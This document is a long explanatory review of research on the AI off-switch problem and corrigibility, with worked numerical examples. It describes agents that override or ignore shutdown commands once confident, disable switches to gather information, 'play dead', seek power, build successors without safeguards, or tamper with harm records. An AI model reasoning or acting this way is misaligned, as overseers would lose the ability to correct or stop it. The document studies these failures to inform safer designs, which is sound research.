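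The inequality also implies that this kind of agent is more likely to bypass an overseer for being too strict than for being too lenient. A careless human who allows every good action and catches only one bad action in twenty still gives the agent a small reason to wait. But if a cautious human stops every bad action and a quarter of the good ones, the agent loses 2.25 in blocked benefits to avoid 2 in harm, so it bypasses the human.

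The five numbers are not always enough, although Wängberg and colleagues present their result as valid for any belief and any pattern of human error. Suppose a good action is equally likely to be worth 1 or 19, and the human blocks every action worth 1 and allows every action worth 19. The average benefit is 10 and the human allows half of the good actions, so the formula gives waiting a value of 5 when the action is good, but the true value is 9.5. The formula is exact if the human's error rate doesn't depend on how good or bad the action is. If people err mostly when little is at stake, as in the β model, the formula gives too low a value for waiting.

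Wängberg and colleagues fit human error into game theory by treating the human as a rational player who sometimes tries to minimise their own utility. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, call this assumption counterintuitive. The calculations are still correct, because with only two options a mistake always means choosing the worse one. Benavoli and colleagues also object, more seriously, that the agent in this model never learns the human's preferences.

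In the version by Benavoli and colleagues, the human first gives the agent a set of comparisons, for example between risottos with different amounts of butter. The agent uses these to estimate the human's utility and then decides whether to defer. Noise can affect both the comparisons and the human's final decision. If the human can make mistakes, the agent defers only when it is sufficiently uncertain about the human's utility. In 1,000 simulations, an agent that kept only its single best estimate of the utility never deferred, unlike agents that kept an approximate posterior. The approximations themselves made relatively little difference.

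### Costs and other sources of information

In the original game, asking the human carries no penalty. Benavoli and colleagues add a penalty for each message and find that an agent with no uncertainty then never defers, even to a perfect human. An uncertain agent defers only if the penalty is smaller than what it expects to gain by asking. In the +10/−20 example, the limit on the penalty is 2 with a perfect human and 1.45 with one who errs 5% of the time. People who want the agent to keep its off switch should therefore make it easy to consult them.

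The game also leaves out any attempt by the agent to influence the human's answer. The Berkeley researchers planned to study this later. They expected the close connection with the value of information to remove any incentive to mislead the human, but did not prove this.

They did point out another limit, which *The Veto Variable* describes as a further condition for deference. If the agent can get the same information elsewhere, it may prefer to disable its off switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. Suppose a free test would show the agent exactly what the action is worth. An agent that disables the switch, runs the test and then chooses can expect 9, compared with 8.45 if it waits for the human who errs 5% of the time. After the test, the agent can't learn anything new from the human's answer, and the human might still stop a good action by mistake. The agent may not need a separate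 test if it has already learned enough from the human's earlier decisions.

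## How learning and wrong models end deference, 2017 to 2022

An agent that defers because it is uncertain also learns from the answers it gets. In the example with payoffs of +10 and −20, the agent starts with a probability of 0.1 that the action is harmful, and the human errs 5% of the time. Suppose that experience lowers the probability of harm to 0.01. The two options are then worth:

Acting at once: 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.7

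Waiting: 0.99 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.01 × 0.05 × 20 ≈ 9.4

The agent now does better by overriding the human. If the probability of harm is q, acting is worth 10 − 30q and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10.5q. These are equal when 19.5q = 0.5, so q = 1/39, or about 2.6%.

The human's answer also stops affecting the agent's decision at the switching point. If q is exactly 1/39, hearing "stop" raises the probability of harm to 1/3, and the action is then worth nothing on average. Below that point, the agent still rates the action as worth taking after the human says "stop". If q is 0.01, a "stop" raises the probability of harm to only 0.16, and the action is still worth about 5.2. A more careful human, with an error rate of 1%, lowers the switching point to about 0.005 but does not remove it.

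If the human allows the action once, the agent's estimate of the probability of harm falls from 0.1 to about 0.006, so the agent has no reason to ask the next time the same action comes up.

### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI and co-wrote the 2015 corrigibility paper, described the general problem in Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*. In his example, an AI assigns a probability of 1/3 to each of three possible utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃. No outcome is close to the best for all three. The AI also believes that people, left to themselves, would achieve a fairly good outcome according to whichever function is correct.

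The AI begins to pursue U₁ and sees its programmers heading for the shutdown button. It infers that U₁ is wrong, which leaves U₂ and U₃ at 50% each. It could pick one of them, pursue their average, or shut down and leave matters to the humans. It prefers shutdown to the average when

½U₂(u) + ½U₃(u) < ½U₂(v₂) + ½U₃(v₃)

Here u is the best outcome the AI can reach for the average, and v₂ and v₃ are the outcomes humans would bring about if U₂ or U₃ were correct. Say the AI's best compromise scores 40 under either function, and humans would reach 60 under the correct one. The AI then shuts down, even though it could reach 100 itself if it knew which function to pursue.

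But the AI can also avoid the shutdown, study the humans until it knows whether U₂ or U₃ is correct, and then pursue that function. This is worth 100 minus the utility it loses by studying them, so it beats shutdown unless that loss is more than 40. Once the AI has learned all it expects to learn, it has no further reason to defer.

Yudkowsky argues that blocking this option by giving the AI uncertainty it cannot resolve by observation would also remove its reason to defer. The AI defers only because it expects human behaviour to fit the correct function, and in that case it can learn the function by watching people. If people would behave the same way whichever function was correct, and the result was good enough under all of them, the AI could probably find something that scored even better under all of them. If nothing could ever settle which function was correct, the AI would again act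 on its average estimate.

Yudkowsky adds that the problem can begin long before the AI has finished learning. If its designers can predict that it will eventually want to run things without interference, a sufficiently capable AI can predict this too, and has a reason to avoid shutdown now. But an AI that expects to find out whether U₂ or U₃ is correct does not yet know which, so it still has a reason to listen to people, though no reason to let them switch it off.

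### Being right and being confidently wrong

An agent may stop deferring because it has learned what people value, or because it has become confident in something false. Only the second is clearly a safety failure. Yudkowsky accepts that if someone could specify a prior from which an AI would reliably learn human values, they could tell it to improve itself as fast as possible.

The blogger Scott Alexander illustrates the bad case in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). An AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour, and its best guess is blue. Humans try to shut it down, arguing that without them it will never be sure of the colour. It asks them for the colour, they answer red, and it kills them all and makes red paperclips. Their answer resolved all of the AI's uncertainty, because it had never doubted that it should make paperclips.

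As in the storage example, the agent cannot tell from its own calculation whether it is well informed or deluded, because either kind of agent may put the probability of harm at 0.01. If the action is good, overriding the human gains 0.5 on average, because it avoids the 5% chance of a mistaken "stop". But if the action is harmful, overriding loses 19, because the result is −20 instead of an average of −1.

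Suppose the designer has reason to think there is a 2% chance that the agent's model is badly mistaken and the action is harmful, and otherwise accepts the agent's 1% estimate of harm. The designer's own probability of harm is then 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01, or about 3%, which is above the switching point, so the designer wants the agent to wait. The agent acts anyway, because its 1% comes from the model and leaves out the chance that the model is wrong.

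### Obedience against inferred preferences

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that makes many decisions. In each round, a human orders an action, and the robot either carries it out or does something else. The reward is a weighted sum of the action's features. The human knows the weights, but the robot has to infer them from the orders. The paper measures the robot's obedience, which is the probability that it follows an order, and its autonomy advantage, which is the extra reward it earns compared with a robot that follows every order.

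Milli and colleagues prove that if a robot's model is correct, maximising expected reward under its posterior never does worse on average than obeying every order, and can do better. The reward-maximising robot obeys every order only if the human never errs. In the long run, it follows an order only when the ordered action is the best one.

Their simulations used ten actions with ten randomly drawn features each, and a human who chose better actions more often but not always. As the robot learned, its obedience fell and its advantage rose towards the maximum. With a more error-prone human, the robot learned more slowly but eventually gained a larger advantage. Successful learning therefore reduces obedience in this model, so an overseer who sees only that fall cannot infer that something has gone wrong.

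The results change when the robot's list of features is wrong. A robot whose list omitted relevant features obeyed less than it should have, and sometimes earned less than if it had followed every order. A robot whose list included irrelevant features obeyed more than one with the correct list, and still eventually reached the maximum advantage. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should include too many features rather than too few.

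A small example shows how a gap in the robot's model of human preferences makes it disobey. Three actions have the feature values (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Any weights that make the middle action better than the first make the third better still, so the model doesn't allow for a person who clearly prefers the middle action. If the human orders the middle action, the robot takes a different one.

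Whether a robot defers also depends on how it learns. A maximum-likelihood robot picks the weights that make the human's orders most probable and ignores any prior. It follows the human's first order if any robot that acts on estimated weights would. Misjudging how error-prone the human is doesn't change its choices, because the mistake scales all its estimated weights equally and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. The fully Bayesian robot has neither property, although it gets the most reward when its model is correct.

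Milli and colleagues use the first property to detect missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders. For each one, it infers weights from that order alone and checks whether they would lead it to choose the ordered action. If they often would not, its model probably cannot express what the human wants, so it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

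### Errors that no instruction can correct

The check works only if the robot correctly perceives the human's orders. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that confuses a good action with a bad one and records both as "a". The human always orders the good action and the robot always predicts "a", so its model seems perfect. When the trial period ends, the robot performs the bad action every time, so if the good action was shutting down, it will never shut down.

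Carey's main example concerns a programming error. The agent can take a safe route worth 1 or a risky route worth 2 − 52θ. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky route is worth either 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has got a sign wrong, in which case the agent calculates the risky route's value as 2 + 52θ. The faulty agent therefore values the risky route at 2 or 54, both more than 1, and takes it whatever the human recommends and whatever it comes to believe about θ.

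A shutdown option partway along the risky route makes no difference, because shutting down is worth 0 and the faulty agent expects at least 2 from continuing. In 5% of cases, the formula is wrong and θ is 1, and the human loses 50, which contributes an average loss of 2.5 across all cases. The human gains at most 2 in any other case, so they expect a loss whatever instructions they give.

Carey points out that a wrong prior can have the same effect. Suppose the agent has the correct formula, but its prior gives θ = 1 a probability of zero. It then values the risky route at 2. The human, who knows that θ is 1, tells it to shut down. Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero, so the agent treats the instruction as one of the human's occasional mistakes and continues.

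The off-switch game theorem is still correct, because it assumes that the agent's beliefs about the human's reward are correct. But people want an off switch mostly for when such assumptions fail. Carey chose payoffs that make a rare fault outweigh everything else, so the example does not show how common such faults would be.

Hard-coding the agent to obey the shutdown command helps in this example. The human recommends the safe route and orders a shutdown if the agent takes the risky one. This strategy earns 1 in the 90% of cases where the formula is correct and 0 otherwise. But if a path to the goal avoids the place where the command works, the faulty agent takes it. A large reward for shutting down makes the healthy agent shut down too. Utility indifference fails if the detour brings even a small benefit, as in Holtman's factory.

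Carey wanted a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify. It would be able to override the rest of the system even if the prior, the reward and the list of actions were all wrong. The agent would also need a small incentive to keep the module. Carey thought such a design was feasible but did not provide one.

### Repeated play and costly questions

Deference can also fail when the agent's model is correct. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) changed three assumptions of the off-switch game: that it lasts one round, that the human never errs, and that asking questions carries no penalty.

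In the repeated version, the game lasts 100 rounds and the agent has two possible actions. It proposes the first, and the human says "off". In a single round, the agent would shut down, because the answer means the action is harmful. With 99 rounds left, it does better by doing nothing for the moment and then proposing the second action. If that action is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1 per round, staying on is worth 49.5 on average and shutting down is worth 0, so the agent ignores the instruction even though it trusts the human completely.

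This happens partly because the human can only say "go ahead" or "off", so "off" covers every kind of refusal. Freedman and Gleave add a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal but keeps the agent running. A rational human then says "off" only if no other action is worth proposing, so the agent has no reason to stay on. This works only if the agent draws that conclusion, and an agent that thinks the human has overlooked a good option will still prefer to stay on.

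Human error becomes a bigger problem over many rounds, because people find long conditional plans harder to judge than single actions. The agent knows this, so it gives their answers less weight. It could ask about one small step at a time, but longer tasks would then require more questions. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that asks, before picking up each mug, whether it should switch itself off. If asking has a downside, the best agent skips some questions.

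They find it somewhat reassuring that when one of these agents ignores "off", it usually pauses or looks for more information, and is unlikely to carry out the plan the human has just rejected. But this is reassuring only while the agent believes the rejection. In the +10/−20 example, an agent that puts the probability of harm at 0.01 would carry out the rejected plan at once.

### Would a better prior keep the agent correctable?

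Russell answered Yudkowsky in an exchange that Alexander published. He argued that an AI can become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers give every better goal a probability of zero. The paperclip AI needs a prior that rules out every possibility except that people want paperclips in one of three colours. Russell expected an AI that starts from a broad, weak prior to act cautiously, ask permission and gradually converge.

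The +10/−20 example shows how much this helps. Suppose several people, whose errors are independent, all tell the agent to stop. The table shows how many people it takes before the agent no longer thinks the action is worthwhile.

| Agent's initial probability of harm | If it thinks people err 5% of the time | If it thinks they err 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 10 |
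| One in a million | 5 | 33 |
| 0 | Never | Never |

Russell is right that a tiny probability is very different from zero. Five reliable people can change the mind of an agent that was almost certain. But the agent has to wait for all five answers, and below the switching point it has no incentive to wait for even the first. The second column shows that a broad prior over goals is not enough if the agent underestimates people's reliability.

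Further evidence sometimes cannot correct an AI's mistaken belief about what a person wants. In a comment on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Gleave imagines an AI that is convinced you love vanilla ice cream. When you ask for chocolate, it decides that you have a bias against admitting your plain tastes. "Likes chocolate" and "likes vanilla but always asks for chocolate" predict the same requests, so an AI that starts at 99 to 1 in favour of vanilla will still be at 99 to 1 after a thousand requests, even though its prior included the truth.

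There may also be too little time. In a block-building task by Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a human and a robot each have one block left to place. The human's design needs both blocks at the side, while the alternative needs one at the side and one on top. The robot assumes that the human chooses as if working alone. A block at the side is then certain under the true design and has a probability of 1/2 under the alternative, where the order doesn't matter. If the robot's prior for the true design is b, its posterior is

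b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

With b = 0.3, this is only 0.46, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the wrong design. If the human puts a block on top, the robot becomes certain of the wrong design. Whenever the robot gives the wrong design a probability above 2/3, nothing the human can do will correct it in time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this by having the robot treat the human's move as a deliberate signal. A human who wanted the wrong design would put a block on top, which leaves no doubt, so a block at the side must mean the right design. This works for any prior that gives both designs some probability, provided the human signals as the robot expects.

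Russell also argued that a small error would be tolerable. If the AI's final goal gives people 99.9% of the utility that the correct goal would, they are probably still far better off than they would be on their own. This is true, but it measures the error by its effect on utility, and a small mistake in the formula can have a large effect. Carey's sign error changes one character and turns a gain of 1 into a loss of 50. Yudkowsky replied that every learning rule anyone then knew how to state would settle on a goal whose pursuit destroys everything people value. Neither Russell nor Yudkowsky proved his claim about where a realistic prior would lead. Alexander identified the crux as whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct.

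Another response is that a well-informed Bayesian agent ought to stop deferring. A request to shut down is evidence about what people want, and an agent with much better evidence should sometimes conclude that the request is a mistake. Milli and colleagues took such an agent as their long-term aim but recommended that robots err on the side of obedience for now. In the +10/−20 example, an agent whose figure of 0.01 is accurate gains about 0.3 per decision by not waiting, so the argument is correct in that case.

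It is hard to know when the figure is accurate. If harm in fact still occurs 10% of the time, the same policy loses 1.45 per decision. The agent's confidence doesn't show that the figure is right, so the designers need an independent check, such as a long record of similar decisions. Until they have one, they need the off switch to work even when the agent is sure that they are wrong. Yudkowsky argues similarly that, under Russell's proposal, a perfect learning rule would produce an AI that nobody needs to correct, but if the programmers left out a line of code, the AI would not let them put it back.

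Yudkowsky thought that uncertainty alone would make an agent defer only if the agent believed that its own final conclusion would be worse than what people would do without it, even after it had accounted for their wish to shut it down. It is hard to see how to build such a belief. If the agent treats humans approaching the shutdown button as evidence of a flaw in its reasoning, it can update on that evidence and will then normally trust the updated reasoning. Yudkowsky compared this to Death in Damascus, a decision theory puzzle in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells you that you will die in whichever of two cities you choose. Some non-standard decision theories can represent that situation, but Yudkowsky did not know whether any could be adapted to make an agent accept shutdown.

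## Whether a Bayesian agent can represent its own ignorance, 2020 to 2026

An agent that is confident in a wrong model stops deferring when people most need it to defer. The agent cannot simply guard against this by reserving some probability, say 5%, for the possibility that every hypothesis on its list is wrong. Bayes' rule requires the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, and "none of these" does not provide one. It also doesn't predict the results of the agent's actions, so the agent cannot calculate an expected utility from it. The designer can leave it out and divide all the probability among the listed hypotheses, or replace it with a definite prediction, which is one more hypothesis that may be wrong.

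Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, argues that the hypotheses a real-world agent considers almost never include the true one. An agent cannot use a hypothesis that takes more computation than it has, and a full description of a world that contains the agent takes more. The researcher Vanessa Kosoy told Filan that the agent is "too big to fit into its own hypothesis space". A commenter on Gelb's essay objected that a learner can sometimes identify the right hypothesis without being able to compute that hypothesis's predictions. This is true in specially built cases, but it doesn't give the agent a complete description of the world.

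### Certain of a false value

Statisticians call this situation misspecification. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that, under certain conditions, the posterior still narrows down to a set of hypotheses, although none of them is true. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved for a wide class of models that it gathers around the hypotheses q with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution p:

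D(p‖q) = Σₓ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

This measures how much worse q predicts the data than p does, on average.

In the +10/−20 example with a human who errs 5% of the time, the agent waits for the human as long as it puts the probability of harm above 2.6%. Suppose it considers only two harm rates, 1% and 20%, and starts with equal probability on each. The true rate is 5%, and the agent sees a record of past actions in which 5% were harmful.

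| Past actions | Harmful | Odds of 1% against 20% | Agent's probability of harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 10.5% | Wait |
| 20 | 1 | 3 to 1 | 5.9% | Wait |
| 60 | 3 | 24 to 1 | 1.8% | Act |
| 200 | 10 | 37,000 to 1 | 1.0% | Act |

After 20 actions the agent's estimate is nearly right, but more evidence makes it worse. The 1% hypothesis fits badly, since it gives ten or more harmful actions in 200 a probability of about 1 in 25,000. But the 20% hypothesis fits even worse, and Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses the agent considers. Once the agent stops asking, it loses about 0.48 per decision on average.

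Berk also showed that the posterior may never converge. If the true rate were about 6.6%, the two hypotheses would be equally close to it, and the agent would swing forever between near-certainty in one and near-certainty in the other.

An agent can test whether all the hypotheses on its list fit the data badly. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the best listed hypothesis with a catch-all predictor that only counts past outcomes. If the true hypothesis is on the list, the chance that the catch-all ever assigns the observed outcomes at least k times as much probability as the best listed hypothesis does is at most 1/k. In the example, a simple counting rule assigns them about 150 times as much after 200 actions, so the agent has good reason to distrust its list. A designer could make the agent defer whenever the catch-all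 predicts this much better, as Milli and colleagues did with their check for missing features.

The agent can't learn from the test what to believe instead, and searching a richer set of hypotheses takes computation. Li and colleagues show that an agent with few predictions left to make may do best to keep a model it thinks is probably wrong. They also tested language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Given only the record of observations, the language models changed their predictions after failures but didn't change their decision about whether to open a richer set of hypotheses.

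### Planning for the worst plausible model

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, keep the Bayesian posterior but change how the agent uses it. The agent takes the most probable world-models until their combined posterior probability exceeds β. It then chooses the plan with the best worst case among those models. In the following example, rewards run from 0 to 1.

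| World-model | Posterior | Value of new method | Value of usual method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.06 | 0 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.04 | 1 | 0 |

An ordinary Bayesian agent averages over the models and chooses the new method, which has an average value of 0.94, against 0.77 for the usual method. With β = 0.95, the pessimistic agent considers only A and B. The worst case is then 0 for the new method and 0.8 for the usual one, so the agent keeps to the usual method. With β = 0.97, it also considers C, and the worst case for both methods is 0. The agent then lets a mentor, either a human or a policy known to be safe, choose the action. It also asks the mentor from time to time when it thinks the mentor might do much better.

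Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that its chance of asking falls to zero. They also prove that it is unlikely to cause anything unprecedented. Let E be an event that a program can recognise within set limits on time and memory. The probability that the agent is never the first to bring about E, unless the mentor chooses the action, is at least

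1 − (1 − β) / (c w(μ))

Here w(μ) is the prior probability of the true environment μ. The constant c compares this with the prior probability of a "doom" model, which matches μ exactly until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. As long as the agent considers the doom model, causing E has a worst case of 0, so the agent prefers any plan with a better worst case and otherwise asks the mentor. If w(μ) is 0.01 and c is 0.001, keeping the risk below 1% requires 1 − β to be at most one in ten million.

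The doom model and the true model make the same predictions until E happens, so no earlier observation can make the doom model less likely relative to the true one. This caution therefore persists as the agent learns, unlike the uncertainty in fully updated deference, which learning removes. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that the caution would also discourage an agent from seizing control of its reward. An ordinary Bayesian agent that is unsure whether its reward comes from the operators' satisfaction or from the number typed on a keyboard would gain by taking over the keyboard to find out. A pessimistic agent would leave the keyboard alone because it considers the possibility that only satisfaction counts.

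However, the theorem assumes that the true environment is on the agent's list. In the harm-rate example, the 1% hypothesis has more than 99.99% of the posterior probability after 200 actions, so an agent with β = 0.9999 considers only that hypothesis. The posterior is also intractable to compute unless the list is very simple.

### Sets of probabilities

If an agent has no learned model of a situation, any single probability it assigns is partly arbitrary. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. The agent can represent it with a set of probability distributions and value each action by its lowest expected utility across the set.

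In the +10/−20 example, suppose the agent knows only that the probability of harm is between 0.5% and 10%. Acting is worth at least 7 and waiting for the human who errs 5% of the time is worth at least 8.45, so an agent that compares worst cases waits. It does so whenever the top of the range is above 2.6%, even if its best single guess is 1%. But worst-case reasoning also applies to the human's error rate. If that rate is uncertain and could be as high as 20%, waiting is worth only 6.8 in the worst case, and the agent acts.

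Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy (2020), in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, proposed a theory of learning in which each hypothesis is a set of possible environments, as an answer to misspecification. An infra-Bayesian agent can have an ordinary prior over several hypotheses, but within each set it assumes the worst. A hypothesis can therefore describe part of the world and leave the rest open. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) describes one type of hypothesis that makes a prediction about one recommended action in each situation and allows any result for the others. The true environment has to be in the set, but the agent doesn't need an exact description of it.

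Gelb illustrates the benefit with a bet. Omega, an excellent predictor, asks one of two yes-or-no questions, and each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. A correct answer wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. A Bayesian who assumes that Omega's choice of question is independent of their answers expects to gain 5 cents. But Omega asks a question they will get wrong whenever one exists, which is three-quarters of the time, so they lose 47.5 cents on average. An infra-Bayesian agent allows for every way Omega might choose the question, and refuses to bet.

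An agent that assumes the worst again after every observation could abandon its earlier plan. The infra-Bayesian update avoids this by keeping track of what the agent would have earned in the cases it has ruled out. Each member of the set has the value λE[f] + b, where f is the reward, λ is a weight and b is the amount carried over from the ruled-out cases. If the set has only one member, the update reduces to Bayes' rule.

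In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working infra-Bayesian agent. In their main test, one of two levers gives a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%. In risky worlds, the better lever sometimes carries a penalty of 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent whose prior put the chance of a risky world at 1% had a catastrophe rate of 65%, compared with 4% for both the infra-Bayesian agent and a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median loss relative to the best policy was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent.

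All these agents had the risky world on their lists, so the experiment shows that the method helps when the probabilities are badly wrong. It doesn't test what happens when the true world is missing from the list. The program also handles only small problems in which the agent's actions don't change its situation.

### A cautious check on each action

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, put the caution into a separate predictor that blocks actions that look too dangerous. The predictor ranks its theories by posterior probability and keeps each theory whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all theories ranked above it. Its estimate of harm is the highest probability of harm under any theory it keeps.

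Suppose three theories have posteriors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and predict that an action will cause harm with probability 1%, 2% and 50% respectively. The average weighted by the posteriors is 6.2%, so a predictor that used it would allow the action under a 10% limit. With α = 0.05, the cautious predictor keeps all three theories and blocks the action. With α = 0.2, it drops the third theory and allows the action.

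Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the predictor never underestimates the risk. In their experiment, the agent chose among ten options that could explode, and the predictor had 1,024 equally likely hypotheses. A 95% guarantee therefore needs α below about 0.00005, and any α above 1/1,024 gives no guarantee. With α close to 0, the predictor blocked almost every action. With intermediate values, it performed about as well as one that used the average.

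The guarantee fails if the true theory is missing. In the harm-rate example, a predictor with α = 0.0001 starts with the 20% hypothesis, which is safe because it overestimates the risk. It drops that hypothesis before the record reaches 200 actions, and from then on it estimates the risk at 1%, a fifth of the true rate. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem the use of partial theories, which might remove the need for a complete true one.

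The predictor may also learn to predict recorded harm instead of actual harm. The theories "harm has occurred" and "the records show harm" predict the same data until someone tampers with the records. With a small enough α, the predictor probably keeps both theories, so it could block the first attempt at tampering, provided tampering counts as harm under the true theory. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in the predictor.

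### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get similar caution from an agent that simply maximises expected reward. The true rewards are between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for a reward of −L, which it never receives. After long experience of good rewards, the agent is wary of new schemes because they can improve its rewards only slightly and could, as far as it knows, bring the much lower reward of −L.

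Let L be 100, and suppose a new plan is worth 1 but carries a 1% risk that every later reward will be −100. Its expected value is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, so the agent prefers a safe plan worth 0.95. It would choose the new plan only if the risk were below about 1 in 2,000.

Under a separate rule, a mentor takes control for the next step whenever the agent's best plan is worth −1 or less. If a plan has a probability p of a permanent −L and is otherwise worth 1, its value is 1 − (L + 1)p. With L = 100, this reaches −1 when p is 2/101, so the mentor takes over once every plan carries a risk of at least about 2%.

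Mentors also take over at random, so the agent can learn from them. At step t this happens with probability t^(−1/3), and the mentor stays in control for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the agent's discount factor. The mentors' share of decisions tends to zero, but slowly. With γ = 0.99, they make about 70% of decisions around step one million and about a quarter around step one billion.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove a bound on regret, which here means how far the agent's prospects fall short of those under its best mentor. Over T steps, the expected sum of the squared shortfalls is at most

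T^(2/3) × [ln T / (4(1 − γ)) + 4(L + 2)² ln(1/w) / m² + 6(L + 1)²]

plus terms that grow more slowly. Here w is the prior probability of the true environment and m is the smallest selection probability among the mentors in the comparison. Because the bound grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall tends to zero. However, this may take a very long time. With L = 100, a single mentor and an environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the bound exceeds the largest possible shortfall until T is more than 10²².

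The safety result concerns any event E that a program can recognise from the agent's history. Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest such program. If

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

for a certain constant C, the agent's own planning never brings about E before a mentor has done so. The reason is that the prior covers all computable environments and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. One of them behaves normally until E happens and then pays −L forever. As with the doom model, nothing before E counts against it. If L is large enough, even a small probability of this environment pulls the value of any action that causes E down to −1 or less. The agent won't choose such an action while it has a better one, and if it has none, the mentor takes over.

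If E takes 20 bits to describe and C is 10, L must be about a billion. Each further bit doubles the required L and multiplies the time before the regret bound becomes informative by roughly 64. The protection also weakens as E recurs, because the agent can bring about E for the nth time only if n log²(n + 1) is greater than L × 2^(−K(E) − C).

The regret bound assumes that the true environment is in the prior, but the proof of the safety result does not. A Bayesian agent can therefore represent an important part of its own ignorance without having the right hypothesis, but it needs a prior that always assigns some probability to a disaster starting now.

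No computer can calculate the prior that Ebtekar and Cohen use. Cohen and Hutter's version can be restricted to events that a program recognises quickly, but it is still very slow to compute. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that neural networks may approximate such a prior well enough. The proof would not cover a network that had learned to ignore unlikely disasters.

The agent also avoids good events that have no precedent. The same result can prevent it from achieving outcomes that require superhuman performance, which no mentor can achieve. More adventurous mentors would help, but the guarantee depends on their judgement and on their acting safely in situations that the agent's earlier actions helped create.

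### Whether the agent would avoid the handover

The value that triggers a handover is the highest that any policy could achieve according to the agent's beliefs. The agent could follow the mentor's policy itself, so it never expects the mentor to do better than it could, and by its own estimate it may lose by handing over control. In the off-switch game, by contrast, the agent expects to gain by waiting.

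The agent still has no direct reason to prevent a handover, because it plans as if it will always stay in control. Ebtekar and Cohen describe how this can go wrong in a similar agent that ignores its shutdown button when it plans. If that agent learns that people will scrap it unless it appears to obey, it may "play dead" when they press the button. It may also try to persuade people or gain power so that they cannot threaten its rewards.

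They expect Golden Handcuffs to be more robust because the trigger is the agent's own estimate, not an outside signal. But this also means that people can't use the trigger as an off switch. If they see a danger that the agent has missed, their objection does not itself cause a handover. They need a separate way to stop the agent, or must wait until a mentor is next in control and can shut it down.

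Cohen and Hutter prove that, with high probability, their agent has no incentive to cause an unprecedented event of the kind their theorem covers. This may discourage it from disabling the handover, which could be such an event. But if technicians regularly disabled the handover for maintenance, doing so would no longer be unprecedented.

The agent might also build a successor without the handcuffs. The safety result would rule this out only if a short enough program could recognise such a successor from the agent's history. Ebtekar and Cohen leave this problem open and warn that a mentor who takes over from the original agent may be unable to stop the successor.

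## Theorems that most goals favour avoiding shutdown, 2021 to 2026

The designs described so far each start from a particular goal or prior, but other researchers have asked how common the incentive to avoid shutdown is among all the goals an agent might have. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) gave the first formal answer. Some researchers expected highly capable agents to seek power, while others thought this credited machines with human instincts. Turner and colleagues counted reward functions, the rules that give each state of the world a numerical reward, and assumed nothing about instincts.

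### Counting reward functions

In Pac-Man, a player next to a ghost can go left and die, or go right and carry on. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, reduce this to a tree with three endings. Going left leads to death, and going right lets the player choose between a cherry and an apple. Suppose the player cares only about the ending, and the endings have rewards of 10, 5 and 0 in one of the six possible orders.

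| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

Staying alive is best in four of the six orderings, but the proof does not require listing them. If a reward function makes death the best ending, swapping the rewards of death and the cherry gives a function that favours going right, and so does swapping the rewards of death and the apple. Each function that favours death therefore has two corresponding functions that favour survival.

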